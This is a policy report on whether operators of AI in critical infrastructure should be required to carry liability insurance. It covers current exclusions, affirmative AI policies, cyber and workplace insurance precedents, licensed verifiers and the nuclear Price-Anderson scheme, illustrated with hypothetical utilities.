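# Mandatory liability insurance for AI in critical infrastructure: setting the requirement, assessing safety and paying claims

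## How liability insurance works and what it covers for AI today

Liability insurance pays what a person or organisation legally owes to others they have harmed. Drivers carry it in case they hit someone, and most countries require them to. One AI policy proposal would extend this requirement to organisations that run AI in critical infrastructure, meaning services such as electricity, water, transport, health care and communications, whose failure endangers life or the economy. These organisations would have to carry insurance that pays the people their AI systems harm, and any that could not get it would not be allowed to run the systems.

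The operator is the organisation that runs the AI in its own service, such as a grid company. Insurers and lawyers often call it the "deployer". The developer is the company that builds the underlying AI model, or the product made from it. A hospital that trains its own model is both operator and developer.

Most recent authors who favour compulsory insurance would place the duty on frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, has asked governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear power operators must, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The infrastructure proposal instead places the duty on the operator, regardless of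 who built the model.

### What the AI does

Some AI systems in infrastructure control equipment. In 2025, for example, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Other systems advise staff, who then act. In July 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of generative AI software that would read equipment outage reports for its control-room engineers. Others decide, or help to decide, who gets a service. Since January 2026, contractors for the US Medicare programme in six states have used AI to screen requests for certain treatments, though only a human clinician can refuse a request.

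These uses go wrong in different ways. When a control system fails, it tends to break something or hurt someone at an identifiable time and place. When an advisory system is wrong, people will argue over whether to blame the software or the engineer who followed its advice. A system that allocates a service may do a little harm in each of thousands of decisions, and nobody may notice until someone adds up the harm. Ordinary liability policies are best suited to control system failures that break equipment, so the example that follows is one of these.

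### One claim, from harm to payment

A hypothetical regional electricity company, Fenland Power, uses an AI system to open and close switches on its lines. In October 2025 a storm brings a line down. The system misreads a sensor and restores the current. The line sparks and starts a fire that burns eleven houses and a warehouse and injures two people.

Fenland had paid an insurer a premium of $400,000 for that year's cover. In return, the insurer promised to pay Fenland's liabilities to others up to a limit of $20 million. Fenland agreed to pay the first $1 million of each loss, called the deductible. The insurer's underwriter chose these figures. An underwriter decides whether to take on a risk, on what terms and at what price. The underwriter could also add exclusions, which remove named kinds of loss from the cover.

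The householders demand compensation and Fenland notifies its insurer. The insurer first checks whether the policy covers the right period and whether any exclusion fits the facts. If the policy applies, the insurer normally hires the lawyers, then settles the case or fights it. The insurer owes the householders money only if Fenland is legally responsible for the damage. To establish that, the householders usually have to show that Fenland was careless. Under strict liability, which applies to some activities, they would not need to prove fault.

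Suppose the bill comes to $27 million. Fenland pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $20 million, and Fenland owes the remaining $6 million. If Fenland cannot pay that $6 million, the victims go without it. The insurer has bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The reinsurer covers everything above the first $5 million of the insurer's loss, so the insurer bears $5 million of its $20 million share and the reinsurer bears $15 million.

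An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, while a claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during it. If the householders do not sue until the spring of 2027, their claim falls on the 2025 policy if Fenland has occurrence cover, and on the 2027 policy if it has claims-made cover. At the moment, this difference could decide whether anyone gets paid. If Fenland's insurer added an AI exclusion at the January 2026 renewal and kept it there, a 2025 occurrence policy would still cover the fire, but a 2027 claims-made policy would not.

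### Cover that never mentions AI

Fenland's 2025 policy probably didn't mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers absorbed AI-related losses under their traditional policies because nothing in the wording excluded them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". The policies are mainly commercial general liability, the standard American business policy against claims for injury and damage, along with professional liability and cyber insurance. The fire would be a general liability claim.

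Most of today's cover is of this silent kind. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight) falls under existing policies but is not priced into them. CSIS gives the paper's figure as more than 90%. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so gains if businesses distrust their existing policies, but others in the insurance trade describe the same problem. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. A mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market found that insurers often cannot tell whether a customer uses AI, and collect little data on it.

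For an operator, silent cover is better than no cover, but it is unreliable because an insurer that never meant to take on a risk has a strong incentive to dispute the first large claim. The insurer also cannot tell how much AI risk it has accumulated across its lines of business, or learn from losses that nobody has labelled as AI losses.

### The exclusions of January 2026

Insurers have begun to write AI out. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers build their policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, an endorsement being a page that amends a policy. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's own description of them:

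| Form | Policy it amends | What it removes, if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 40 47 is the exclusion that matters most to an infrastructure operator, because it removes cover for bodily injury and damage to physical property from the general liability policy. Those are the losses that a failing grid or pump is most likely to cause. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published a table that matched 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of corporate policy. By CSIS's count, cover was available in only 13 of the 112 combinations and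 limited in another nine. Bodily injury and damage to physical property were among the few risks still covered, under general and product liability.

Whether the exclusion applies to Fenland's fire depends on how generative AI is defined. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, defines it as a machine-based learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big “I”, the trade association for American independent insurance agents, separates generative AI from "regular" AI, which processes data and makes decisions. On that reading, a switching controller is regular AI and the exclusion does not apply. But a command to close a switch is arguably a response, and an insurer facing a $20 million payment would argue that it is. The insurer's case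 would be much stronger if Fenland had built its controller on a large language model.

Some insurers have written exclusions that leave less room for dispute. W.R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant could trigger it just by alleging that AI played a part. Brokers dislike wording this broad. Nick Studer, who runs the broker Marsh's risk business, objects that when AI is one of several causes of a familiar kind of accident, nobody will be able to separate it from the others (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). For example, a downed line, a faulty sensor and a bad software decision all contributed to Fenland's fire. The difficulty is real, though Marsh also has an interest here because it earns its money by placing cover.

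Insurers have reasons for excluding AI. Lyons points out that one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and that insurers have little loss history for pricing them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped to write the ISO forms, told Jergler that without an exclusion, underwriters might refuse to cover a customer at all. Actual losses still look small. In October 2026 Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date". Lawsuits are rising fast, but the prominent ones that CSIS lists concern copyright and chatbots rather than critical infrastructure.

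### How far the exclusions have spread

American insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators. In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers to exclude AI-related damage, a figure most later accounts repeat. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* summarises a review by Insuraviews, a firm that tracks filings, of forms filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. The review found that regulators had approved just over 41% of the generative AI exclusions and refused fewer than 1%. More than half were neither approved nor refused, and filings still awaiting a decision may explain much of the gap between the two approval figures. Both counts suggest that regulators rarely refuse these exclusions. Their reasons for refusing included overbroad wording,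 missing definitions and conflicts with new state AI laws.

About 40% of these exclusions went into umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a basic policy reaches its limit. This matters more to a utility than to a shop. Companies buy excess policies to cover losses like Fenland's uninsured $6 million.

Approval allows an insurer to use a form but does not require it to. AIG, for instance, obtained permission and said it had no current plans to use it. In July 2026 Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted the ISO wording, and a lawyer Jergler interviewed thought some would hold back for fear of losing customers. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force by August. That count does not show what share of policies carry an exclusion, which is what an operator or a legislator would most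 like to know.

In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for agentic AI, meaning AI that takes actions. These could settle the argument over Fenland's controller against Fenland.

### Policies that name AI

There is now a small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI, called affirmative cover. It is sold as an endorsement to an existing policy or as a separate policy. Trout and colleagues put the highest limit at $50 million. Armilla, which is backed by Lloyd's insurers, offers up to $25 million, and AIUC offers up to $50 million.

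Some of these products would not help the householders. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when an AI system's error rate exceeds a level that the insurer and customer agreed beforehand, which makes it closer to a warranty than to liability cover. AXA XL's endorsement of October 2024 covers data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the European Union's AI Act. It applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so it does not cover an operator that relies on someone else's model.

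Testudo, which launched in January 2026, comes closer with a claims-made policy for businesses that use other companies' generative AI. According to Big “I”, the harms covered include bodily injury and property damage that result from relying on or interacting with AI outputs. It is unclear whether a switching controller would count as generative AI under the policy.

The newest products are written with AI agents in mind. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that Cowbell will sell a standalone policy from 1 January 2027. It applies when there is an "AI Incident", which includes an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or producing unsafe output. The policy combines liability cover with first-party cover, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. The liability cover may pay for injury or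 property damage that follows from "an autonomous digital action", which fits Fenland's fire fairly well. However, Cowbell is aiming the policy at small and medium-sized firms, and few grid companies are small.

Coalition, a cyber insurer, announced AI coverage endorsements in early December. Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026) describes cover for faulty technology services, published content, regulatory penalties and hijacked AI accounts. These are mostly financial losses rather than physical damage such as house fires.

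Fenland's $27 million would fall within the limit of a $50 million policy, but the losses from a long blackout across a large city would exceed it. Trout and colleagues judge that the largest deployments will need limits 10 to 100 times higher than today's, and they call the current products expensive, scarce and often narrow. Their criticism is easier to believe because the lead author's own company sells in this market. They also think that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers build shared data, standards and testing. Because that may not happen, a legislator should not rely on it when setting a minimum limit today.

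In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that make AI a priority for specialised insurance, back insurers with a national reserve system and designate three regions as pilot zones. As CSIS describes them, these measures encourage insurers to sell cover but do not require operators to buy it.

### What the operator can recover from the developer

Fenland's contract will probably limit how much of its loss it can recover from the company that built its AI. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid it in the twelve months before the event, and CSIS finds comparable terms at Anthropic and other model providers. If Fenland had paid $600,000 in fees over that year, it could recover at most $600,000 of its $27 million loss. The main exception is intellectual property. Several large providers promise to cover customers sued for infringement,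 but they make no such promise for death or injury.

Large customers often accept these terms because only a handful of companies supply frontier models. The evidence is about those companies, and a manufacturer of grid control equipment might accept more liability. An operator should check the terms before signing, since any liability the developer does not accept stays with the operator and its insurer.

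The cap does not bind the householders, who never signed the contract, so they could try suing the developer directly. How hard that would be depends on where they live. The European Union's revised product liability rules of 2024 treat software as a product, but British law mostly does not, so a claimant in Britain has to prove negligence against a standard of care that the AI industry has yet to establish. The developer's insurance is also limited. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, when it already faced claims in the billions.

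## Whether to make the insurance compulsory

Fenland chose to buy its $20 million of cover. A government that wants every operator to carry insurance, or to carry more of it, needs a reason to override such choices. The usual reason is that some companies can do far more harm than they could pay for.

### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they do

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could owe more in damages than it can pay. Even if a court orders it to pay $2 billion, it can lose only what it owns. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, explain that victims then go without full compensation, and that the company takes too little care because much of the loss from an accident would fall on other people.

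Suppose a company called Calder Water has $200 million in assets and lets an AI system control the chemicals added to a city's drinking water. Each year the system has a 1% chance of poisoning the supply and causing $2 billion of harm, for which Calder would be liable. For $5 million a year, Calder could run independent sensors that shut the system off when the dose is wrong. The sensors would halve the chance of the accident.

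Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Spending $5 million on the sensors would reduce it from $20 million a year to $10 million, so society would gain $10 million. But Calder cannot lose more than its $200 million, so its own expected loss would fall only from $2 million to $1 million. A company that considered only its own costs would not spend $5 million to save $1 million.

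If the law required Calder to carry $1 billion of cover, the accident would cost the insurer $1 billion and Calder its $200 million. The sensors would reduce the insurer's expected claims by $5 million a year and Calder's own expected losses by $1 million. Leaving aside its expenses and profit, the insurer would charge Calder $10 million a year without the sensors and $5 million with them. Installing the sensors would therefore save Calder $6 million a year in total, which is $1 million more than they cost.

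All this depends on the discount. An insurer that cannot tell whether the sensors work has no reason to cut the premium, and then Calder is back to saving $1 million. Any discount smaller than $4 million leaves Calder better off without the sensors. The amount of cover matters too:

| Calder's cover | What victims receive after the accident | What the sensors save Calder and its insurer each year |
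|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $1 million |
| $50 million | $250 million | $1.25 million |
| $1 billion | $1.2 billion | $6 million |
| $1.8 billion | $2 billion | $10 million |

The sensors pay for themselves only once the cover reaches $800 million. A mandate set at $50 million, about the highest limit now on sale, would give the victims slightly more money but would not change Calder's decision about the sensors.

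Calder would not buy $1 billion of cover by choice. The accident would bankrupt it with or without insurance, so the premium would buy protection only for other people. Weil (2026) makes the same point about AI developers in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, and concludes that the market will not produce cover for the largest harms unless the law requires it.

Compulsory insurance would also make the AI system more expensive to run. Calder would pay up to $10 million a year in premiums on top of the $2 million risk to its own assets, and some operators in its position would stop using the system. Weil regards this as the intended effect of the mandate. That is right if the premium roughly matches the risk. But insurers charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, as Faure and Li point out, so a mandate could also lead operators to give up a system that is safer than the staff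 or software it replaced.

### An assessor that loses money when it is wrong

Weil, a law professor, also prefers insurers because he thinks they have a financial reason to judge an AI system's safety accurately. An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. Its money stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it also has reason to keep checking on the customer and to require repairs before renewing the policy.

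For rare disasters, this discipline works slowly. If Calder's insurer wrongly put the yearly chance of the accident at 0.5% and charged $5 million instead of $10 million, it would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and would look like a good underwriter throughout. An insurer with a hundred similar customers would discover the error much sooner, but there are few large grid companies and no two run quite the same system. Insurers' capital rules and reinsurers may catch some of these errors earlier.

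### Whether the argument carries over to operators

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists several reasons why frontier developers take too little care. They are racing for a huge market. Each pays the full cost of its safety research while its competitors share the benefit, and each would like the others to protect the industry's reputation. A large enough catastrophe would leave them insolvent. They are also young companies with an optimistic culture, and young organisations tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

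Trout adds that a winner's curse probably applies. If ten companies estimate how dangerous a new system is and the most optimistic one deploys it first, that company has probably underestimated the danger. An outside insurer can correct for this because it makes its own estimate and has its own money at stake.

Only part of the list applies to an operator. A regional electricity monopoly isn't competing for a trillion-dollar market. But a bad enough accident could still make it insolvent, and the utilities that hand control to AI earliest are likely to be the ones with the highest opinion of it. Trout, the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also treats compulsion as a fallback. The first choice in the essay is for AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, with a mandate to follow if they don't.

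In 2020 the European Parliament called for a law that would make operators of "high-risk" AI carry liability insurance. Faure and Li object that the regulatory definition of high risk is the wrong test for compulsory insurance. The draft AI Act counted recruitment software as high-risk because it affects people's dignity and prospects, but a faulty hiring tool is unlikely to bankrupt its user. They would require insurance only where an application could do serious damage and leave the liable party insolvent, and where insurers already offer enough cover.

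By that test, critical infrastructure is a better candidate than most uses of AI. Calder qualifies, but not every operator does. A national grid company with tens of billions in assets might be able to pay for most accidents itself, as BP did without outside insurance after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Faure and Li would therefore let companies meet the duty with any reliable financial security, such as a bank guarantee, a bond or reserves that a regulator has checked. Many hospitals already pool their malpractice losses instead of buying insurance, and the same pools could cover losses from an AI tool that misleads a doctor.

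This flexibility can weaken outside scrutiny of the AI. A bank guarantee pays the victims, but the bank cares much more about whether the company can repay it than about how the AI works. Large companies often insure themselves through a subsidiary, called a captive, and Trout objects that a captive is not independent enough to restrain its parent. A legislator who mainly wants victims to be paid can accept all of these arrangements, but getting an outside assessor means requiring an insurer that the operator does not control.

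The compensation argument is also limited because many of the people an operator harms are already insured. Home insurance would probably pay to rebuild most of the houses in Fenland's fire, and the home insurers would then try to recover the money from Fenland. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that broad strict liability for AI would duplicate cover that people already hold and raise the total cost of insurance, which could leave them worse off unless the gain in safety is large. This argument about liability rules also applies to any insurance mandate that relies on them. It is weakest where victims have too little cover of their own, or none.

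### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else will bear the loss, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose Calder also faces a 2% yearly chance of a chemical leak that would do $100 million of damage, and an $800,000 precaution would halve that chance. Without insurance, Calder would pay for the whole leak itself, so the precaution saves it $1 million a year on average and is worth taking. With a policy that leaves Calder only a $10 million deductible, the precaution saves it just $100,000 a year on average, so Calder will skip it unless the insurer requires or rewards it.

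Some scholars, among them Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, doubt for this reason that insurance can do much of a regulator's work. In Trout's summary, the sceptics hold that insurance produces moral hazard by default and that insurers' safety efforts only mitigate a problem insurance created. Trout replies that insurance can still reduce harm where customers already had too little reason to take care. Calder's two accidents show how both can be right. Calder would have guarded against the $100 million leak without insurance, so the insurer can at best restore the care that its policy removed. But the insurer can add care against the $2 billion poisoning, which Calder would not have guarded against even if uninsured. Compulsory insurance is therefore easier to defend for losses the operator could not pay than for those it could.

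Adverse selection is a different problem. Suppose ten careful operators each have expected losses of $1 million a year and ten careless ones $3 million, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. It charges everyone the average, $2 million. The careful operators stop buying because the cover is poor value, and the insurer then has to charge the rest $3 million. Some evidence suggests that AI buyers behave this way. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions, in which businesses that had suffered severe failures of generative AI showed more demand for cover than other businesses.

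A mandate stops careful operators from leaving, which is an advantage over a voluntary market. But it does not help the insurer tell careful operators from careless ones. Until the insurer can do that, the careful operators subsidise the careless, and neither group gains by improving.

### What insurers have done about risk before

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest recent precedent for AI insurance. Cyber insurers also faced a fast-changing technology and had little loss data. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, judge that these insurers largely failed to make their customers safer.

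The failure began with a lack of data. Companies had no general duty to report ransomware or other attacks, and most kept quiet, so insurers could not learn how often attacks happened or what they cost. Insurers relied on long questionnaires to assess customers, but these often missed how well a company had set up its defences. They mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less for insurance, like Calder without its discount. Brokers and customers pressed for light assessments, and insurers that asked for more risked losing business to rivals. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware claims surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled the premiums of many policyholders.

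Schwarcz and Wolff also argue that insurers did more to limit their customers' liability than to reduce the risk. The lawyers insurers supply after an attack sometimes discourage investigators from recording what went wrong, because a claimant could use the record in court. This can prevent even the insurer from learning which defences failed. Trout accepts that this happens and that stopping it requires laws on disclosure and liability.

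Trout, however, thinks the verdict on cyber insurers is out of date. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and have agreed on some required defences, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout also points out that the industry's loss ratios, the share of premium income paid out in claims, are well controlled. A well-controlled ratio is good evidence that insurers can charge enough to survive, but weak evidence that anyone is safer. An insurer that collects $100 million and pays out $70 million has a loss ratio of 70%. If it doubles its prices and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 35% without preventing any attacks.

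Even crude pricing has some effect, as Trout argues, because a premium that rises with a company's size or use of AI discourages the company from taking on too much. A flat $10 million premium might lead Calder not to use the AI system at all, but would not lead it to install the sensors.

CSIS offers evidence for both sides. It concludes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers were doing. It also credits underwriters' requirements with shaping corporate security during decades when Congress passed only narrow laws. These findings are compatible because an insurer can require every customer to use multi-factor authentication without knowing which ones have set it up properly.

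How far the record of cyber insurance applies to infrastructure depends on the kind of harm. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with crashes of self-driving vehicles, which are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to model. Fires and blackouts are just as hard to hide, but they are much rarer, and investigators may not be able to establish what part the AI played. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with laws that require companies to report risks and incidents. Those reports would be useful to insurers whether or not insurance became compulsory.

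Workplace insurance is a more hopeful precedent. In the 1910s American states began to make employers liable for injuries at work without proof of fault, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout reports that injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. The timing fits, but it is unclear from this figure how much of the fall was due to insurance, because machinery, working practices and the mix of jobs also changed. The new liability rule also gave employers a reason to prevent injuries even if they carried no insurance. Hazards in Calder's AI system would also be harder for an insurer to see than an unguarded saw was for a factory inspector in 1930.

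### Whether AI risk is insurable yet

A mandate is of little use if insurers will not sell the cover. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can take on a risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI in October 2025. They found that it violates three of them under traditional insurance models:

| Type | Criterion | The difficulty with generative AI | Violated |
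|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Random losses | Without systematic validation, it is hard to tell whether failures are random | No |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | Bad code could disrupt services on a massive scale | Yes |
| Actuarial | Average loss | Single incidents can be very costly | Yes |
| Actuarial | Loss frequency | Data are scarce, but losses should become frequent enough in the medium term | No |
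| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to verify the risk and how customers manage it | Yes |
| Market | Adequate premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps beyond what small firms can afford | No |
| Market | Acceptable limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Societal | Public policy | Some cover may conflict with social norms | No |
| Societal | Legal permissibility | The law on AI, liability and copyright is still changing | No |

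CSIS reports this assessment inconsistently. In its opening judgments, it lists loss frequency among the three failed criteria, but later in the same paper it lists average loss instead. The later list matches the original assessment, which expects the frequency problem to ease. CSIS counts five of the other criteria as presenting some difficulty and one as presenting little.

Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. The ratings cover every business use of generative AI, so they reflect copyright suits and defamation as well as physical accidents. They find "traditional" AI, which makes predictions or classifications within a narrow task, relatively insurable because its risks are easier to predict and the law is clearer. Many industrial control systems use this traditional kind of AI. Running a network with a large language model is closer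 to the generative AI uses rated in the table.

A law could address each of these failures. It could cap the cover it requires, which limits how much an insurer can lose on one policy, and oblige operators to open their records and systems to the insurer. Insurers also don't need a long loss history before they start. Weil notes that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had one. Trout adds that an insurer can test an AI system by trying to make it fail, which is much cheaper than doing the same to a reactor.

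Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers, opposes compulsory insurance for AI. In its response to the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, it argued that mandatory insurance works only when the risks are similar enough and the market has sufficient data, competition, willing insurers and reinsurance. It said AI is far from meeting these conditions. It predicted higher premiums, too little cover for some of the companies that would need it, and less freedom for insurers to design their policies.

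Insurers have an interest in keeping that freedom, but part of the objection is sound. If no insurer will cover an application, a duty to insure becomes a ban on using it. Faure and Li warn that compulsory insurance would make insurers the licensors of AI in practice, and partly for that reason they accept other forms of security. For a power grid, a legislator might accept such a ban and let the operator keep its existing controls until someone will insure the new ones. The ban is harder to accept if insurers are refusing a whole class of systems because they do not understand them.

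Other parts of Insurance Europe's case are weaker when applied to infrastructure. It notes that there is no register of AI operators like those for vehicles, but governments generally know who runs the grid and the hospitals. It also warns that policyholders would neglect prevention because they expect the insurer to pay, which is equally true of the voluntary policies its members sell. However, compulsory schemes sometimes make this problem worse. Under European motor insurance rules, an insurer must pay the victim even if the policyholder broke the contract, so it cannot threaten to refuse the claim.

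In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that the worry about insurability is exaggerated. They say existing liability policies already cover AI without mentioning it, and policies that name AI will grow as cyber insurance did, from a tiny market to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham doubts that insurers make good regulators, but he is confident that they will sell the cover. Abraham and Sharkey also want courts to treat bodily injury and property damage separately from other AI liabilities, which would help infrastructure operators.

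The exclusions of January 2026 weaken the first part of this prediction, because they can remove the silent cover it relies on. Growth in policies that name AI is more plausible, because customers want them. More than two-thirds of respondents to the Geneva Association's survey said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that covered generative AI. Jia and colleagues call this figure surprisingly high and treat it with caution. But a growing market would not solve Calder's problem, because companies will buy cover to protect their own assets, and Calder has only $200 million of them. The case for compulsory insurance rests on the $1.8 billion in losses that would fall on other people.

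### Licensed verifiers instead of insurers

The main alternative to compulsory insurance is a system of licensed verifiers, private bodies that a government approves to certify AI developers or their systems. American bills call them independent verification organizations. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea, in which the government sets safety outcomes and competing private regulators work out how to achieve them. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date.

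Weil describes three versions:

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's AI law | Lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a pilot; certification helps a company in court but does not fully shield it | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Requires the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers, which report to federal overseers | Introduced in the US House in July 2026 |
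| California's SB 813 | Would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met an accredited body's standards | Failed in the 2026 session |

The argument for offering a shield from lawsuits is that companies hide their problems when they fear being sued. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that immunity could in principle encourage them to be open with auditors, so that someone catches a fault before it does harm. This is a serious argument, given what Schwarcz and Wolff found about lawyers and cyber incidents. But as Weil objects, a company with a shield has little reason to do more than the certificate requires. The victims of a certified system may also have nobody to sue.

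Weil's main complaint is that developers would typically choose and pay the body that certifies them, so a strict verifier would lose customers to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities could shop for a favourable rating.

Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that passes everyone. They also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified electrical products for more than a century although manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil answers that the government would need much of the expertise it was trying to hire in order to spot lenient verifiers. Weil adds that Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for honest tests today because the people a toaster might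 burn are also the people who decide whether to buy it. People who live downwind of Fenland's power lines have no such influence over its choice of software.

Weil opposes these bills, and the contrast between insurers and paid auditors is less sharp than Weil suggests. Insurers also compete for customers, and in the cyber market that competition kept assessments light. Weil concedes that in a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurer, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. As a remedy, Weil proposes making insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect.

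The two approaches can also work together. CSIS recommends licensing verifiers so that underwriters have reliable information for setting premiums, and Weil would let an insurer hire an independent firm to do the technical work. The firm would then answer to a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong, whereas under the verifier bills it would usually answer to the company it was assessing.

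The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 also leave a gap for infrastructure, because both deal with developers. A certificate for the model inside Fenland's controller would give an insurer little information about whether Fenland had connected it to a faulty sensor or whether anyone in the control room could override it, so someone would still have to examine the operator.

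## How nuclear operators are insured and inspected

The Price-Anderson Act has required American nuclear plants to carry liability insurance since 1957, and the insurers send engineers to inspect them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that utilities could not get affordable insurance before the Act and largely refused to build reactors without it. AI operators may soon face the same problem. The Act also capped what a plant's owner could owe. At first, private insurers supplied $60 million of cover for each accident and the government another $500 million.

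### Who pays after an accident

The reactor owners have since taken over the government's share. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, gives the July 2025 figures in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's insurer | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
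| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Beyond that | Nobody, unless Congress votes for more relief | Undecided |

Only one insurer, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), sells the first layer. ANI is a pool of insurance companies that share the risk, and in 2025 its annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. The layer's $500 million has to last for the lifetime of the site, according to ANI's *Insurance*.

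The second layer consists of retrospective premiums, which owners pay only after an accident. The owner of each large reactor owes an equal share, whoever caused the accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If an accident at a plant with one reactor does $8 billion of harm, ANI pays $500 million and reactor owners pay the remaining $7.5 billion. That is about $79 million for each of the 95 reactors, including the one that had the accident.

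Reactor owners would pay the $15 billion only after an accident, and the American Nuclear Society notes that they can pay in annual instalments. Victims of a very large accident might therefore wait years for their money and would depend on the owners staying solvent. Once payments pass 15% of the money available, a federal court has to approve a plan for who gets paid first.

If the accident caused $30 billion of harm, the three layers would cover about $16.3 billion, and the owners would owe nothing more. Congress has promised only to consider further relief.

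Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but victims can claim on a separate policy that the law requires. The AI exclusions of January 2026 are similar, but they may leave victims with no policy to claim on.

### Why the operator carries the liability

A reactor's designer, builder, parts suppliers or lenders might share the blame for an accident. Price-Anderson channels the liability to the operator, whose insurance pays even if a supplier was at fault. After a serious release of radiation, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

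Channelling liability to the operator lets it buy all the cover that insurers are willing to offer for an accident. If five companies each needed cover for the same accident, insurers willing to risk $500 million in total could offer each only $100 million. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that channelling reduces litigation, because nobody has to divide up the blame.

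Investors care about this protection. In July 2026 a Japanese plan to help fund $40 billion of reactors in Tennessee and Alabama stalled because the lenders feared being held liable for a meltdown. American officials had told them they would not be, but had not put it in writing, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

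The disadvantage is that suppliers have less to fear from their own mistakes. Reason's *Who Should Pay for Nuclear Accidents?* objects that the Act shields equipment makers completely, even though faulty parts contributed to the Three Mile Island accident.

### What Three Mile Island cost

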